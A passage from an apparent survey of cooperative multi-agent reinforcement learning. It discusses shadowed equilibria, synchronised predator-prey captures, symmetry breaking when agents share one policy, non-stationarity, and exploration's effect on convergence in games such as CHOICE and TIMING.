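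Whether an equilibrium is "shadowed", in Matignon and colleagues' term, depends only on the reward table. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the lowest reward that can follow when one agent leaves the equilibrium is below the lowest that can follow when one agent leaves that joint action. In the climbing game, the reward can fall to −30 if one agent leaves "both choose A", but only to 0 if one agent leaves "both choose C". "Both choose C" therefore shadows "both choose A", the best equilibrium, even though "both choose C" is not an equilibrium itself.

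The shadowing test can miss games that mislead learners. In TIMING, an agent that deviates alone from either equilibrium gets −2, so waiting together does not shadow pressing together. In Wei and Luke's game, the lowest reward after a deviation is 0 from both "both choose A" and "both choose C", so the second does not shadow the first. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) describes relative overgeneralisation as the result of a shadowed equilibrium. That is true of the climbing game, but Wei and Luke's agents drift to C without a shadowed equilibrium.

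### Predators that must capture together

Fernandez and colleagues tested whether recent algorithms could overcome this kind of trap in their predator-prey game, which has the same rewards as TIMING for joint and failed attempts. They call a task a synchronisation task if it has at least one state in which some joint attempt is better than every combination of neutral actions, such as moving, and some failed attempt is worse than all of them. The comparison includes later rewards as well as the immediate one.

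In this game, called Synchronized Predator-Prey, eight predators hunt eight randomly moving prey. A predator can move, stay still or, if it is next to a prey, try to capture it. A successful capture removes the prey and its captors from the grid. An episode ends after 200 steps or when every possible sub-team has made a capture, so four pairs can earn a total reward of at most 40.

The experiment had four configurations. A capture needed either two or three predators, and they either all used the same capture action or each had to use a different one. The three-predator configurations had nine predators on the grid. The versions with different actions combine the difficulties of TIMING and CHOICE, because the predators must act at the same moment and also divide the capture actions among themselves.

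The third column of the table shows how much harder this makes the task. It gives the rate at which each partner must attempt a capture before an agent benefits from attempting one too. The calculation assumes that the required predators are already beside the prey, that the team's total penalty for a failed attempt is 2, and that each partner divides its attempts evenly among the capture actions. The last two columns give results for two of the three algorithms.

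| Predators needed | Capture actions | Required rate of attempts | DCG | QGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same | 14% | Strong | Marginal |
| 2 | Different | 25% | Marginal | Failed |
| 3 | Same | 29% | Failed | Failed |
| 3 | Different | 46% | Failed | Failed |

All three algorithms let the agents exchange information before they act. DCG (deep coordination graphs) learns a payoff for each pair of actions that two linked agents can take, and the agents pass messages along the links to find a good joint action. QGNN uses a graph neural network, which combines data from connected agents. DICG also uses a graph neural network, but it computes at each step how much weight each agent should give the others. It did not solve the task either. Fernandez and colleagues trained ten separate models for each test.

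They suggest that DCG fails with three predators because it represents payoffs only for pairs. Another possible cause, based on the calculation, is that a third predator doubles how often each partner needs to make an attempt. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

Without the penalty, all three algorithms solved the game with two predators, and only DICG failed when a capture needed three. Other studies also point to the penalty as the main obstacle. In *UneVEn* (2020), QMIX and VDN solved a similar predator-prey task once it had no penalty. These two standard methods train agents together by combining their separate values into a single team value.

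Published results differ for a penalty of 2. In *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), independent learners, VDN and QMIX all earned 0 in a game with eight predators. But in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VDN learned to capture at a penalty of 2 and failed completely at 4.

The threshold may help to explain this. In the version of the game in *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each predator chooses among six actions, so a partner acting at random beside the prey attempts a capture about 17% of the time. That is just above the 14% threshold for a penalty of 2 but below the 22% threshold for a penalty of 4. Small differences in exploration or learning could therefore decide the outcome at the lower penalty. The calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores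 later rewards and the steps when no partner is near.

More recently, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger penalties in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, comparing several methods at penalties of 0, 2 and 5. All of them did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, the existing methods increasingly avoided capturing and ended with returns near 0, while the paper's new method still performed well at 5.

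Tao and colleagues also built one-step games in which only a few joint actions earn a positive reward and a single agent's deviation brings a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions earn a positive reward. The new method found the best one every time, while QMIX found only the one with the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions earn a positive reward, and even the new method had trouble finding them. At that size, agents are penalized for failed attempts and must also search for a long time before they first succeed.

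### Is communication necessary?

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that agents need to communicate to solve synchronisation tasks, because the algorithms no longer solved the game without any links between the agents. But for DCG, removing the links also removes the payoffs for pairs of actions, so it adds up a separate value for each agent, as VDN does. The agents may have failed because they could not exchange messages or because the algorithm could no longer represent an action that earns a reward only when two agents take it together.

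The rules of the game favour the second explanation, at least when all predators use the same capture action. Each predator sees a 5-by-5 area centred on itself. If it stands next to a prey, every other square next to that prey is within this area, so it can see whether another predator is in position, and that predator can see it too. Both could follow the rule "capture when enough predators are beside the prey" without exchanging messages. They might occasionally make mistakes, for example when two prey are close together, but they usually have the information they need to follow the rule and lack only a way to learn it.

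*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes relative overgeneralisation during training from relative overgeneralisation when trained agents act. The second kind occurs if the agents would do better by knowing each other's actions as they choose their own. Messages between trained agents can address the second kind, but changing only the training may be enough for the first.

Several methods have solved very similar tasks without messages between the trained agents. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) used the eight-predator game from *Deep Coordination Graphs*, in which a lone attempt carries a penalty of 2. During training, the algorithm could use information from all agents, and it gave more weight to joint actions that might be better than the current choice. After training, each agent acted only on its own observations and past actions. Both versions of the method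 learned to capture prey, while QMIX failed.

*CURO* (2022) reports that a method that trains agents on a series of tasks, combined with QMIX, solved the two-predator game with a penalty of 2. QMIX's agents also act separately after training. The method then solved a harder game with 16 predators and 16 prey on a 16-by-16 grid, in which at least three predators had to capture at the same step. Fernandez and colleagues' algorithms had failed when a capture needed three predators, even though their agents could communicate.

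Some successful methods rely on communication, so their success is not evidence that agents can do without it. In the method of Tao and colleagues, agents choose actions over several rounds within each time step, and each agent receives the whole team's choices from the previous round, which is a form of communication. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced DICG, reports that DICG solved a penalised predator-prey game, but its agents also share information, and two predators only need to be next to the prey to capture it. Fernandez and colleagues point out that this game is not a synchronisation task by their definition.

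Agents can also coordinate without messages if they can see each other's choices and have time to respond. Palmer and colleagues built the climbing game into a grid world in which two firefighters each make one irreversible choice that determines the outcome. Independent learners that gave less weight to disappointing results mostly reached good outcomes when the firefighters could see each other while choosing, but settled on worse ones when they couldn't.

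Another method by Palmer and colleagues reached the best outcome in both layouts. It estimates the range of total rewards that each course of action brings when the agents coordinate, and discards episodes whose total reward falls outside that range. The agents remained independent learners and sent no messages. Agents can therefore learn to act at the same moment without communicating, even when the game punishes failed attempts, though communication can make synchronisation easier.

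The predator-prey games in which agents succeeded without messages all used a single capture action. If two predators must take different capture actions, neither can tell which one to take from seeing that its partner is in position.

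## How do two agents settle who takes which target?

Two predators that must use different capture actions have to settle who takes which, but neither knows which action the other is about to take. CHOICE isolates this problem because two agents that pick the same plate earn 0 rather than a penalty.

Equilibrium selection is the problem of getting agents to settle on the same joint action when several are equally good. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as the difficulty that remains when agents share a reward, because the objective is clear but separate agents still have to select the same optimum. Game theorists also use the term for choosing among equilibria of unequal value. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it in this broader sense, and its method relies on all agents preferring the equilibrium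 with the highest reward. That preference favours pressing in TIMING, but it doesn't help agents choose between the two equilibria in CHOICE, because both give 10.

Matignon and colleagues call the narrower problem "Pareto-selection". An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. When the agents share a reward, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are those with the highest reward. A game has a Pareto-selection problem if at least two of its Pareto-optimal equilibria are incompatible, meaning the reward falls when one agent follows the first equilibrium and its partner follows the second. In CHOICE, agents who follow different equilibria end up on the same plate.

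Having several best outcomes does not always create this problem. In the penalty game, suppose the pair earned 10 instead of a penalty when one agent chose A and the other chose C. Four joint actions would then earn 10, and each agent could choose A or C without having to match the other. Fulda and Ventura point out that agents may still coordinate even when the equilibria are incompatible, depending on the rewards and on how the agents explore.

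### Different plates or the same plate

Swapping the names of one agent's plates turns CHOICE into a matching game, where the pair earns 10 for choosing the same name. An independent learner doesn't use the names, because it keeps only one Q-value for each action. Two independent learners with separate, equal starting values therefore have the same chance of success in both games.

The swap changes the plate names for only one agent, so it requires a way to tell the agents apart. If both agents follow the same policy and receive the same input, the matching game and CHOICE are not equivalent. For example, agents that always pick plate 1 earn 10 on every step of the matching game and 0 on every step of CHOICE.

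Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give a general account of this difference. They define a team's reward by first combining the agents' efforts on each task into a score and then combining the scores. In CHOICE, a plate scores 1 if at least one agent is on it, and the reward depends on the lower of the two scores. In the matching game, a plate scores 1 only if both agents are on it, and the reward depends on the higher score.

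They then compare the best reward agents can earn when they may behave differently with the best they can earn when they must all behave alike. If each agent has to commit to one plate, a pair that behaves alike loses the entire reward in CHOICE but nothing in the matching game. If agents could divide their effort, two agents that each put half into each plate would earn half the reward in CHOICE.

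### Independent learners can coordinate

Claus and Boutilier tested learners on the matching version. They first considered independent learners that explore uniformly, picking actions at random throughout and never using what they have learned. Whichever action an agent takes, its partner matches it half the time, so both Q-values approach 5. Chance may leave one value slightly above the other, but the two agents need not end up preferring the same action.

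In their experiment, the learners instead used Boltzmann exploration, the temperature rule from the penalty game. An agent picks action a with probability

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(b)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all actions b.

A single success can begin to coordinate the agents. Suppose all Q-values in CHOICE start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and T is 1. If the agent picks plate 1 and its partner picks plate 2, the reward of 10 raises the value of each agent's choice to 1. Each then repeats its choice with probability 0.73. They repeat the successful combination 53% of the time and swap plates another 7%, so their chance of success rises from 50% to about 61%.

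If both agents then go to plate 1, the first agent's value for that plate drops from 1 to 0.9. Its partner's values stay at 0 for plate 1 and 1 for plate 2, so the agents still prefer different plates. Further successes strengthen these preferences, and the falling temperature makes the agents follow them more closely.

Over Claus and Boutilier's 100 trials, the average probability of choosing a best joint action rose from about one half to nearly 1 within about 50 interactions. The trials split about evenly between the two equilibria. The Q-values of the actions the agents settled on tended towards 10, and those of the other actions towards 0. Individual trials progressed less smoothly than the average, and lowering the temperature faster could make the agents coordinate much sooner.

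Joint-action learners did slightly better after the same number of interactions, but knowing all four payoffs changed little about how they chose. The experiment shows that independent learners can succeed even when the reward depends on both agents. In TIMING and the climbing game, failed attempts make the best action look bad, whereas in CHOICE a failed attempt earns 0 and either plate can become the right one.

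The textbook section *12.10 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar pattern in a game where two agents choose between football and shopping. It plots eight learning runs with different starting points, and every run ended with both agents choosing the same activity.

### Why one policy for both agents earns at most 5

Many modern systems use parameter sharing, in which one neural network controls every agent and learns from all their experience. This makes learning more efficient than giving each agent its own learner, but it can remove the differences that allowed Claus and Boutilier's agents to coordinate.

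Suppose both agents in CHOICE use a policy that picks plate 1 with probability p, and they make their random choices separately. The agents differ if the first picks plate 1 and the second picks plate 2, or the reverse. The probability is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

The squared term cannot be negative, so the agents differ at most half the time, and their expected reward is at most 5, which they reach at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 they earn 1.8 on average, and at p = 1 they always collide.

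*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves this limit for the same game with a reward of 1, called the XOR game. More training cannot overcome the limit, because no shared policy can do better without an input that distinguishes the agents.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar game with two identical taxis. One group of passengers needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The taxis earn 2 if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. The best policy they can share is for each to toss its own coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

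Changing only one taxi's policy does not improve this result, because the other taxi still tosses a coin and makes a different trip from the first half the time, whatever the first does. Emmons and colleagues proved more generally that if no small change to a shared policy improves the reward when every agent makes it, then no agent can improve the reward by changing its policy alone.

The coin toss is still unstable. If one taxi starts to favour trips home, even slightly, the other does better by always driving to work. To see how common such instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions. In 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game, the best shared policy they found involved random choices and was therefore unstable in this way.

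Agents with separate policies can learn to take different plates because a small difference between their policies grows. Suppose one agent in CHOICE picks plate 1 with probability p and the other with probability q. Their expected reward is 10[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)], which changes at a rate of 10(1 − 2q) as p rises and 10(1 − 2p) as q rises. If p is 0.55 and q is 0.45, the first agent gains by raising p and the second by lowering q, so the probabilities move further apart until each agent always takes its own plate.

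However, separate policies are not enough on their own. If p and q both start at 0.4 and both agents follow these rates exactly, p and q rise together to 0.5 and stop. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can learn the game if agents estimate the rates from random samples. The errors in these estimates push the policies apart.

### Labels and starting positions

The simplest way to distinguish agents that share a network is to give each one an identity label as part of its input. The network can then learn to pick plate 1 when the label is 1 and plate 2 when the label is 2. The labels do not determine which agent takes which plate, so the network still has to learn an assignment unless a designer imposes one.

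Fu and colleagues tested labels in a game called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite corners of a map and must swap places, but the bridge between them is too narrow for both, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. At each step, the agents receive a penalty that grows with their distance from their goals. A shared policy scored −0.64 without labels and −0.48 with them. Two separate policies also scored −0.48, which is the best possible result.

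Fu and colleagues also compared these approaches on ten maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a team of game units fights computer-controlled enemies. Adding labels to a shared policy improved its win rate on nine of the maps. When five units fought six, labels raised the shared policy's win rate from 35% to 89%, while separate policies won 44% of battles. On a map with a larger team, the shared policy with labels won 91% and separate policies won only 13%, probably because many separate networks are harder to train. They recommend always including information specific to each agent in its input. Because battles involve much more than dividing up roles, the StarCraft results are weaker evidence about symmetry than the Bridge results.

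*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the labels from agents that shared a policy, and the agents failed to coordinate. The paper attributes this to updates that affected every agent in the same way and amplified small random errors. Some teams with labels also failed, for different reasons.

Other methods share only part of the network or share it only among some agents. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically measures how much agents differ and regroups them accordingly, with each group sharing one network. Grouping can preserve useful differences between agents, but such a measure could not separate two identical agents in CHOICE.

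Agents can use different starting positions instead of labels to decide who takes which target. In TRAVEL without assigned plates, the rule "go to the nearer plate" succeeds if each agent starts closer to a different plate and fails if both start closer to the same one. If the agents can see each other, "the agent further left takes the left plate" works in more cases, but it fails if they start level with each other. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of separate policies disappeared as agents' observations became richer, because agents with the same network could then behave differently.

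### Random choices and memory

Agents with no labels and the same starting position can still settle on different plates if they choose at random and remember what happened. Suppose both keep their plate after a success and, after a failure, pick again between the two plates with equal probability. They choose different plates in the first round with probability ½, and after each collision they have the same chance in the next round. The first success therefore comes in round two on average, and more than 99% of pairs succeed within seven rounds.

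The limit of 5 still holds in the first round, but after a success one agent remembers plate 1 and the other plate 2, so the same rule gives them different actions. Over ten rounds, they earn about 9 per round on average. Neither has to see or predict the other's choice, because both learn from the shared reward at the same time whether to keep their plates.

The draw must be random. If agents instead always switched plates after a failure, two that collided on plate 1 would collide on plate 2, then on plate 1 again, and never separate. A biased draw works but takes longer. If both agents choose plate 1 with probability 0.9 on each redraw, they need 5.6 rounds on average.

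Fulda and Ventura's learning algorithm contains a more gradual version of this rule. Each time an agent receives the highest reward it knows of, it raises the probability p of the action it just took to p + α(1 − p). With α = 0.1, one success in CHOICE raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.55. With α = 1, one success raises it to 1, so the agent keeps its plate from then on. The method assumes that the agents already know a reward of 10 is possible. If they took 0 to be the highest reward, an early collision could make both keep choosing the same plate.

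In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) study agents that must separate within a single step. They build on Angluin's 1980 proof that identical processors without names cannot break their symmetry by deterministic rules. In their method, every agent draws a random number at each step and broadcasts it to the team. Each agent then ignores information about team-mates with lower numbers, so agents with the same network process different information and can choose different actions.

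On the XOR game, the method succeeded every time, both with two agents and two actions and with three agents that had to pick three different actions. Standard methods with a shared policy never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action. When the agents sampled their actions, they succeeded 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three, the same as random play. Adding randomness by temporarily switching off parts of the network did not help, so the agents needed a way to use their random numbers to assign roles.

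Patil and colleagues found that when agents chased food that reappeared in random places, the method did about as well without the random ranking. The changing positions already gave the agents different inputs.

The two-plate games do not allow communication, so the agents cannot broadcast numbers, but repeated play can serve the same purpose. If two agents each broadcast k random bits, their numbers are identical with probability 1/2ᵏ. If they instead follow the redraw rule for k rounds, the probability that they never separate is also 1/2ᵏ. The agents only need to know whether their random choices differed, and they can learn this from the reward in each round.

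Separation by chance is much slower with more agents. If n agents each pick one of n plates at random, they all pick different plates with probability n!/nⁿ. That is 22% for three agents but less than 4% for five, who would need 26 rounds on average if they all redrew after each failure. Patil and colleagues' learners also struggled with about this many agents, even though they had extra rewards to guide them and the broadcast numbers contained enough information to assign every role.

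Chance determines which agent ends up on which plate, so agents from different pairs may collide when they meet. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) call this "mutually incompatible symmetry breaking" in *Expected Return Symmetries*.

A pair that stays together can also lose its assignment if the agents keep exploring. With ε = 0.1, each agent strays from its plate on 5% of steps, and exactly one of them strays on 9.5%. The resulting collision makes both agents redraw, even though their assignment was working. In the long run, they succeed on about 84% of steps, compared with 90.5% if they returned to their old plates after each collision. If they redrew only after several failures in a row, they would keep a working assignment longer but also take longer to find one.

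## What changes when both agents are learning at once?

In CHOICE, two agents that have settled on an assignment can lose it when one of them deviates from it. More generally, an independent learner has difficulty because its partner's behavior keeps changing, both because the partner is learning and because it sometimes acts at random.

### An average that moves

In a one-agent problem, fixed probabilities determine which situation s′ follows when the agent takes action a in situation s. With two agents, the result also depends on the partner's action b. An agent that ignores its partner therefore faces an average over everything the partner might do:

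P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here π(b | s) is the probability that the partner's current policy picks b in situation s, and the sum runs over all b. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of this formula for any number of agents. The rules of the game, P(s′ | s, a, b), stay the same, but the average on the left changes whenever the partner updates π. This change is called non-stationarity.

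Suppose both agents in TRAVEL are one step from their plates. If the partner steps onto its plate with probability 0.2, stepping forward earns the agent 10 with that same probability, so the move is worth 2 (ignoring what might follow a miss). If the partner learns to step forward with probability 0.9, the move is worth 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate rises only to 6.6 on average after ten more tries. If the agent instead averages all its past rewards equally and has already tried the move 1,000 times, it needs another 1,000 tries to reach 5.5.

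If the partner kept one policy, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) point out in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* that Q-learning then finds the correct values, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls suitably. This guarantee no longer applies when all the agents learn. They may still converge, and a shared reward makes that more likely, but proving it requires a separate argument.

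### When the partner strays

A partner that has finished learning still adds noise if it explores. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them does so on a given step is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Matignon and colleagues use "global exploration" for the probability that at least one agent explores on a given step. When each agent explores with probability ε = 0.1, global exploration is 0.19 for two agents, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten. Agents depart from their preferred actions less often than this, because a random pick can be the preferred action. With two agents and two actions each, at least one agent departs on just under 10% of steps. In a test with 270 agents, Matignon and colleagues cut ε to 0.0005, which kept global exploration at about 13%.

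When both agents are learning, neither can tell whether the other's unexpected action is exploration or a change of policy. If one changes its own policy in response to exploration, the other may adapt in turn, and the two can undo what they have learned. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem.

Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners on a small game in which coordination can fail. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which ends in a reward of 7, and a state in which both agents must pick the same action to get the best reward. Without a penalty for a mismatch, the learners reached the best outcome in all 200 trials. With a penalty of 100, they reached it in 6% of trials and took the safe route in the rest. Matignon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the penalty, which makes the better route look bad, but the agents also explored throughout,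 with ε = 0.05.

One stray step can do lasting damage. Suppose a match pays 10 and both agents have learned to pick A, which each values at 10, while B is still at its starting value of 0. If the partner then strays to B, the pair gets −100. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, the first agent's value for A drops from 10 to −1, so it tries B next time. The partner has returned to A, so they mismatch again, and the partner's value for A also drops to −1. Both now value B at −10 and return to A. But the matching state looks nearly worthless, and within a few more visits the first agent turns to the safe route. From then on, it reaches the matching state only when it explores.

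The safe route may even be the right choice for agents that never stop exploring. If each agent strays on 2.5% of visits, they mismatch on 4.9% of visits, and the matching state is worth only about 4.6 on average. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) makes the general point that an agent that must keep exploring can have a different best reply from one that is free to stop. Standard Q-learning accounts for the partner's future slips but not the agent's own, because its update rule assumes the agent will take its best action next. It would value the matching state at 7.25, so close to 7 that a single penalty can reverse the agent's preference.

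### What the convergence theorem promises

Claus and Boutilier argued that agents will nevertheless settle down if they explore less and less. Their theorem covers repeated one-step games with a shared reward, and applies to both independent and joint-action learners. It has four conditions:

- The learning rate α falls over time so that the sum of all its values is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies, but a constant 0.1 does not.
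- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- At every step, each agent has a nonzero probability of choosing each action.
- The probability that an agent picks an action other than the one it currently rates best tends to 0.

Let E(t) be the probability that the agents play an equilibrium at step t, given what they have learned so far. Under these conditions, for any δ and η greater than 0, there is a step T such that

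Pr(|E(t) − 1| < η) > 1 − δ for all t > T

In other words, after enough steps the agents are almost certain to be playing an equilibrium almost all the time.

Claus and Boutilier support this with an informal argument. Leaving an equilibrium generally takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as exploration fades. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, one of them has a better reply and will eventually discover it while the other keeps its strategy fixed. With a shared reward, each such switch raises the reward of both agents, so the switches cannot cycle and must end at an equilibrium.

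*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents a theorem by Leslie and Collins (2005) that the Q-values of two independent learners with identical payoffs converge in a repeated game. Those learners keep some randomness in their choices, so they may end up only near an equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that no convergence result exists for more than two Q-learners that have no information about each other.

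The theorem does not guarantee that agents reach the best equilibrium. Suppose both agents in TIMING prefer waiting until they first press together, and each explores with probability 1/t at step t. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, each agent tries pressing infinitely often, and every condition on exploration holds. But the probability that both try it on step t is 1/(4t²), which shrinks so fast that a fraction 2/π of such pairs, or about 64%, never press together and so continue to prefer waiting.

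The theorem also gives no practical limit on how long the agents take to reach an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier warn that the guarantee may have little value in complicated games. Each switch towards an equilibrium can take longer than the last, as in the climbing game, and the falling learning rate adds to the delay by making old estimates harder to change.

Arslan and Yüksel address this by having each agent keep one policy throughout a long phase, apart from occasional experiments. The average that each agent faces then stays constant during the phase, so ordinary Q-learning can estimate it. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is no longer close to the best reply either switches to a policy that is or, with a fixed probability, keeps its old one. Arslan and Yüksel proved that with long enough phases and rare enough experiments, the agents play an equilibrium with a probability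 as close to 1 as desired. Their proof covers games with many situations as well as one-step games.

In CHOICE, two agents on the same plate can separate by chance because each has the option of keeping its old policy, much as they can with random redraws. In TIMING, however, two waiting agents that rarely experiment keep waiting. The method also needs all the agents to start and end their phases together, which *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* argues may be undesirable in a fully distributed system.

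### One resting point or several

Agents can also keep exploring at a constant rate instead of reducing it to zero, and that rate affects which policies they end up with. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2025), studied this for Q-learners that use the temperature rule in large games with randomly drawn payoffs. They looked for fixed points, which are combinations of policies that learning no longer changes. Above a critical exploration rate, the agents reached the same fixed point from every starting point. Below it, games with aligned payoffs had several fixed points, and the one the agents reached depended on where they started.

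The critical rate rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. For many players, the results suggest that it approaches

T = (1 + g) √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718, and g runs from 0 for unrelated payoffs to 1 for identical ones. (The unit of T is scaled to the size of the game.) Chan and colleagues checked the theory by simulating 40 random games for each setting, with 100 starting points per game. The simulations broadly agreed with it, though the predicted critical rate tended to be too high, especially for unrelated payoffs.

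The same calculation is easy for the two-plate games. In CHOICE, let the first agent pick plate 1 with probability p, and let m = 2p − 1. At a fixed point the partner picks plate 1 with probability 1 − p, and m satisfies

m = tanh(5m / T)

When T is 5 or more, the only solution is m = 0, so both agents choose at random and earn 5 on average. Below 5, two more solutions appear, one for each way of dividing the plates. At T = 2 each agent goes to its own plate 99.3% of the time, and the pair earns about 9.9.

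More exploration helps in TIMING. Below a temperature of about 0.46, there is a fixed point at which both agents mostly wait. That fixed point disappears at higher temperatures, and at T = 0.5 the only remaining one is where both agents press on nearly every step. At T = 2 they still press 99.7% of the time, so this temperature would suit both games.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the critical rate is a reasonable setting because it is the lowest rate that guarantees a single result and avoids the worst equilibria. They leave open which rate is best. In TIMING, a rate just above critical removes the bad result. In CHOICE, the critical rate leaves only random play, because the pair needs more than one possible result to divide the plates.

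### Does success require arriving together?

Azusa Yamaguchi's *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examined non-stationarity on a larger scale. Agents on a square grid had to reach a single goal. The grids were 8, 16, 24 or 32 squares wide, and the number of agents ranged from 3.125% to 50% of the number of squares. Yamaguchi left out the most crowded 32-wide grid, leaving 19 combinations with 2 to 288 agents, and trained each with 50 random seeds for up to 1,500 episodes.

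Two measures define the results. The first is the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The second is a stability index, which is high when the errors in the learners' predictions vary little during training. Yamaguchi treats variation in these errors as a sign of "kernel drift", the movement of the average that each agent faces. The measures give three regimes:

| Regime | Where it appeared | What the agents did |
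|---|---|---|
| Coordinated and stable | Small, sparse grids | All usually reached the goal |
| Fragile | Between the other two | Success repeatedly collapsed and recovered |
| Jammed or disordered | Large or crowded grids | All almost never reached the goal |

The boundaries between the regimes depend partly on which grids the study included, because each threshold is the 60th percentile of its measure across all combinations. The evidence on drift is also less consistent than the three regimes suggest. The main text gives the jammed regime a low stability index, but the appendix reports small error variation on large, jammed grids, which would make the index high.

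Yamaguchi also measured the spread of arrival times. On the 16-wide grid with 16 agents, the spread shrank quickly while the rate at which all the agents reached the goal rose. On the 24-wide grid with 18 agents, both measures repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Across all the combinations of grid size and number of agents, the rate of all agents reaching the goal was high only where the spread was small. Yamaguchi concludes that synchronisation is necessary for sustained coordination.

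The rules of the game do not support this conclusion. An agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, whenever it arrives, and can then stay there. The time limit on the 8-wide grid is 64 steps, so two agents that arrive on steps 10 and 60 succeed just as fully as two that arrive on steps 10 and 11. A simpler explanation is that skill produces both the small spread in arrival times and the success. Agents that know a short route all arrive early, which keeps the spread small, while an agent that still wanders increases the spread and may run out of time. To test whether synchronisation matters in itself, one could hold back a trained agent for 20 steps and see whether the team still succeeds. In this game it should, unless the delay makes the agents block each other or uses up the remaining time.

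The stopping rule may also exaggerate the failures on crowded grids. An episode ends when the team's total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. For 32 agents the target is 25.6, which the first 30 to arrive can reach before the last two get there. If the tests used the same rule, an episode in which almost every agent arrived would count as a failure.

The agents were not fully independent learners either, because they shared one network and a store of past experience. In the run without agent labels, which used 25 seeds on the two smaller grids, the error variation stayed low, success no longer changed with density, and the three regimes disappeared. According to the abstract, removing the labels "removes drift entirely", but the paper's formula splits drift into a part that all agents share and a part that comes from differences between them. Removing labels eliminates only the second part. The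 first remains because each time identical agents update their shared policy, each agent faces partners that have just changed.

Sharing a policy may itself cause problems. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperation collapsed under exploration for reasons beyond conflicting incentives or too much noise. The collapse coincided with a decline in the quality of the network's learned representations. So although Yamaguchi's experiment shows that teams with a shared network do worse on large or crowded grids, it cannot show how much of this comes from non-stationarity.

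### Learners that take turns worse than chance

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which learning made agents' timing worse than chance. In the paper's Honey-Jar Game, each agent starts two moves from a single prize and chooses every round whether to move or stay. An agent that arrives alone earns 100, but if all the agents arrive on the same round, none earns anything. In games with three or more agents, if some but not all arrive together, those that arrive each get a small fixed share. The episode ends once any agent arrives, and the next begins from the same starting positions.

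The study's main score is 1 if the agents take perfect turns winning alone. For two agents, it is 0.25 if the same one always wins and 0 if they always tie. Two independent Q-learners scored 0.322, while two agents that moved at random scored 0.486. With five agents, the Q-learners scored 0.062 and the random agents scored 0.243. The Q-learners could see who had won the previous episode, so they had the information they needed to alternate. Without that memory, two agents with fixed, non-random policies could not take turns, because every episode would play out the same way.

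Random players do fairly well because their arrival times vary. Two of them avoid a tie in about 82% of episodes, and each is equally likely to win. The learners' scores rose early in training, then fell below the random level as the exploration rate ε dropped from 0.9 towards 0.004. A common measure of fairness, the lowest total reward divided by the highest, often stayed above 0.9, so it did not reveal the problem.

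Papadopoulos and colleagues list non-stationarity as one of four likely causes. The others are the long delay before an agent is rewarded for yielding, the lack of signals between agents, and each agent's pursuit of its own reward. They did not test these causes separately. They used one set of learning parameters and one family of games, and describe the result as a documented failure case. A version with a neural network did about as badly with three agents.

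Turn-taking games and meeting games reward different behavior. An agent earns a reward for reaching the honey jar alone and keeps its own winnings, so the two agents' interests conflict. If they shared the reward, one agent could always take the jar while the other stayed back, and they would earn the full 100 every time. They would have divided the roles as successfully as any pair in CHOICE but would score only 0.25 for turn-taking. Two agents that always rush to the jar together score 0, but the same habit would earn the full reward in TRAVEL if their routes were equally long.

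## Can agents succeed by optimism, without predicting the partner?

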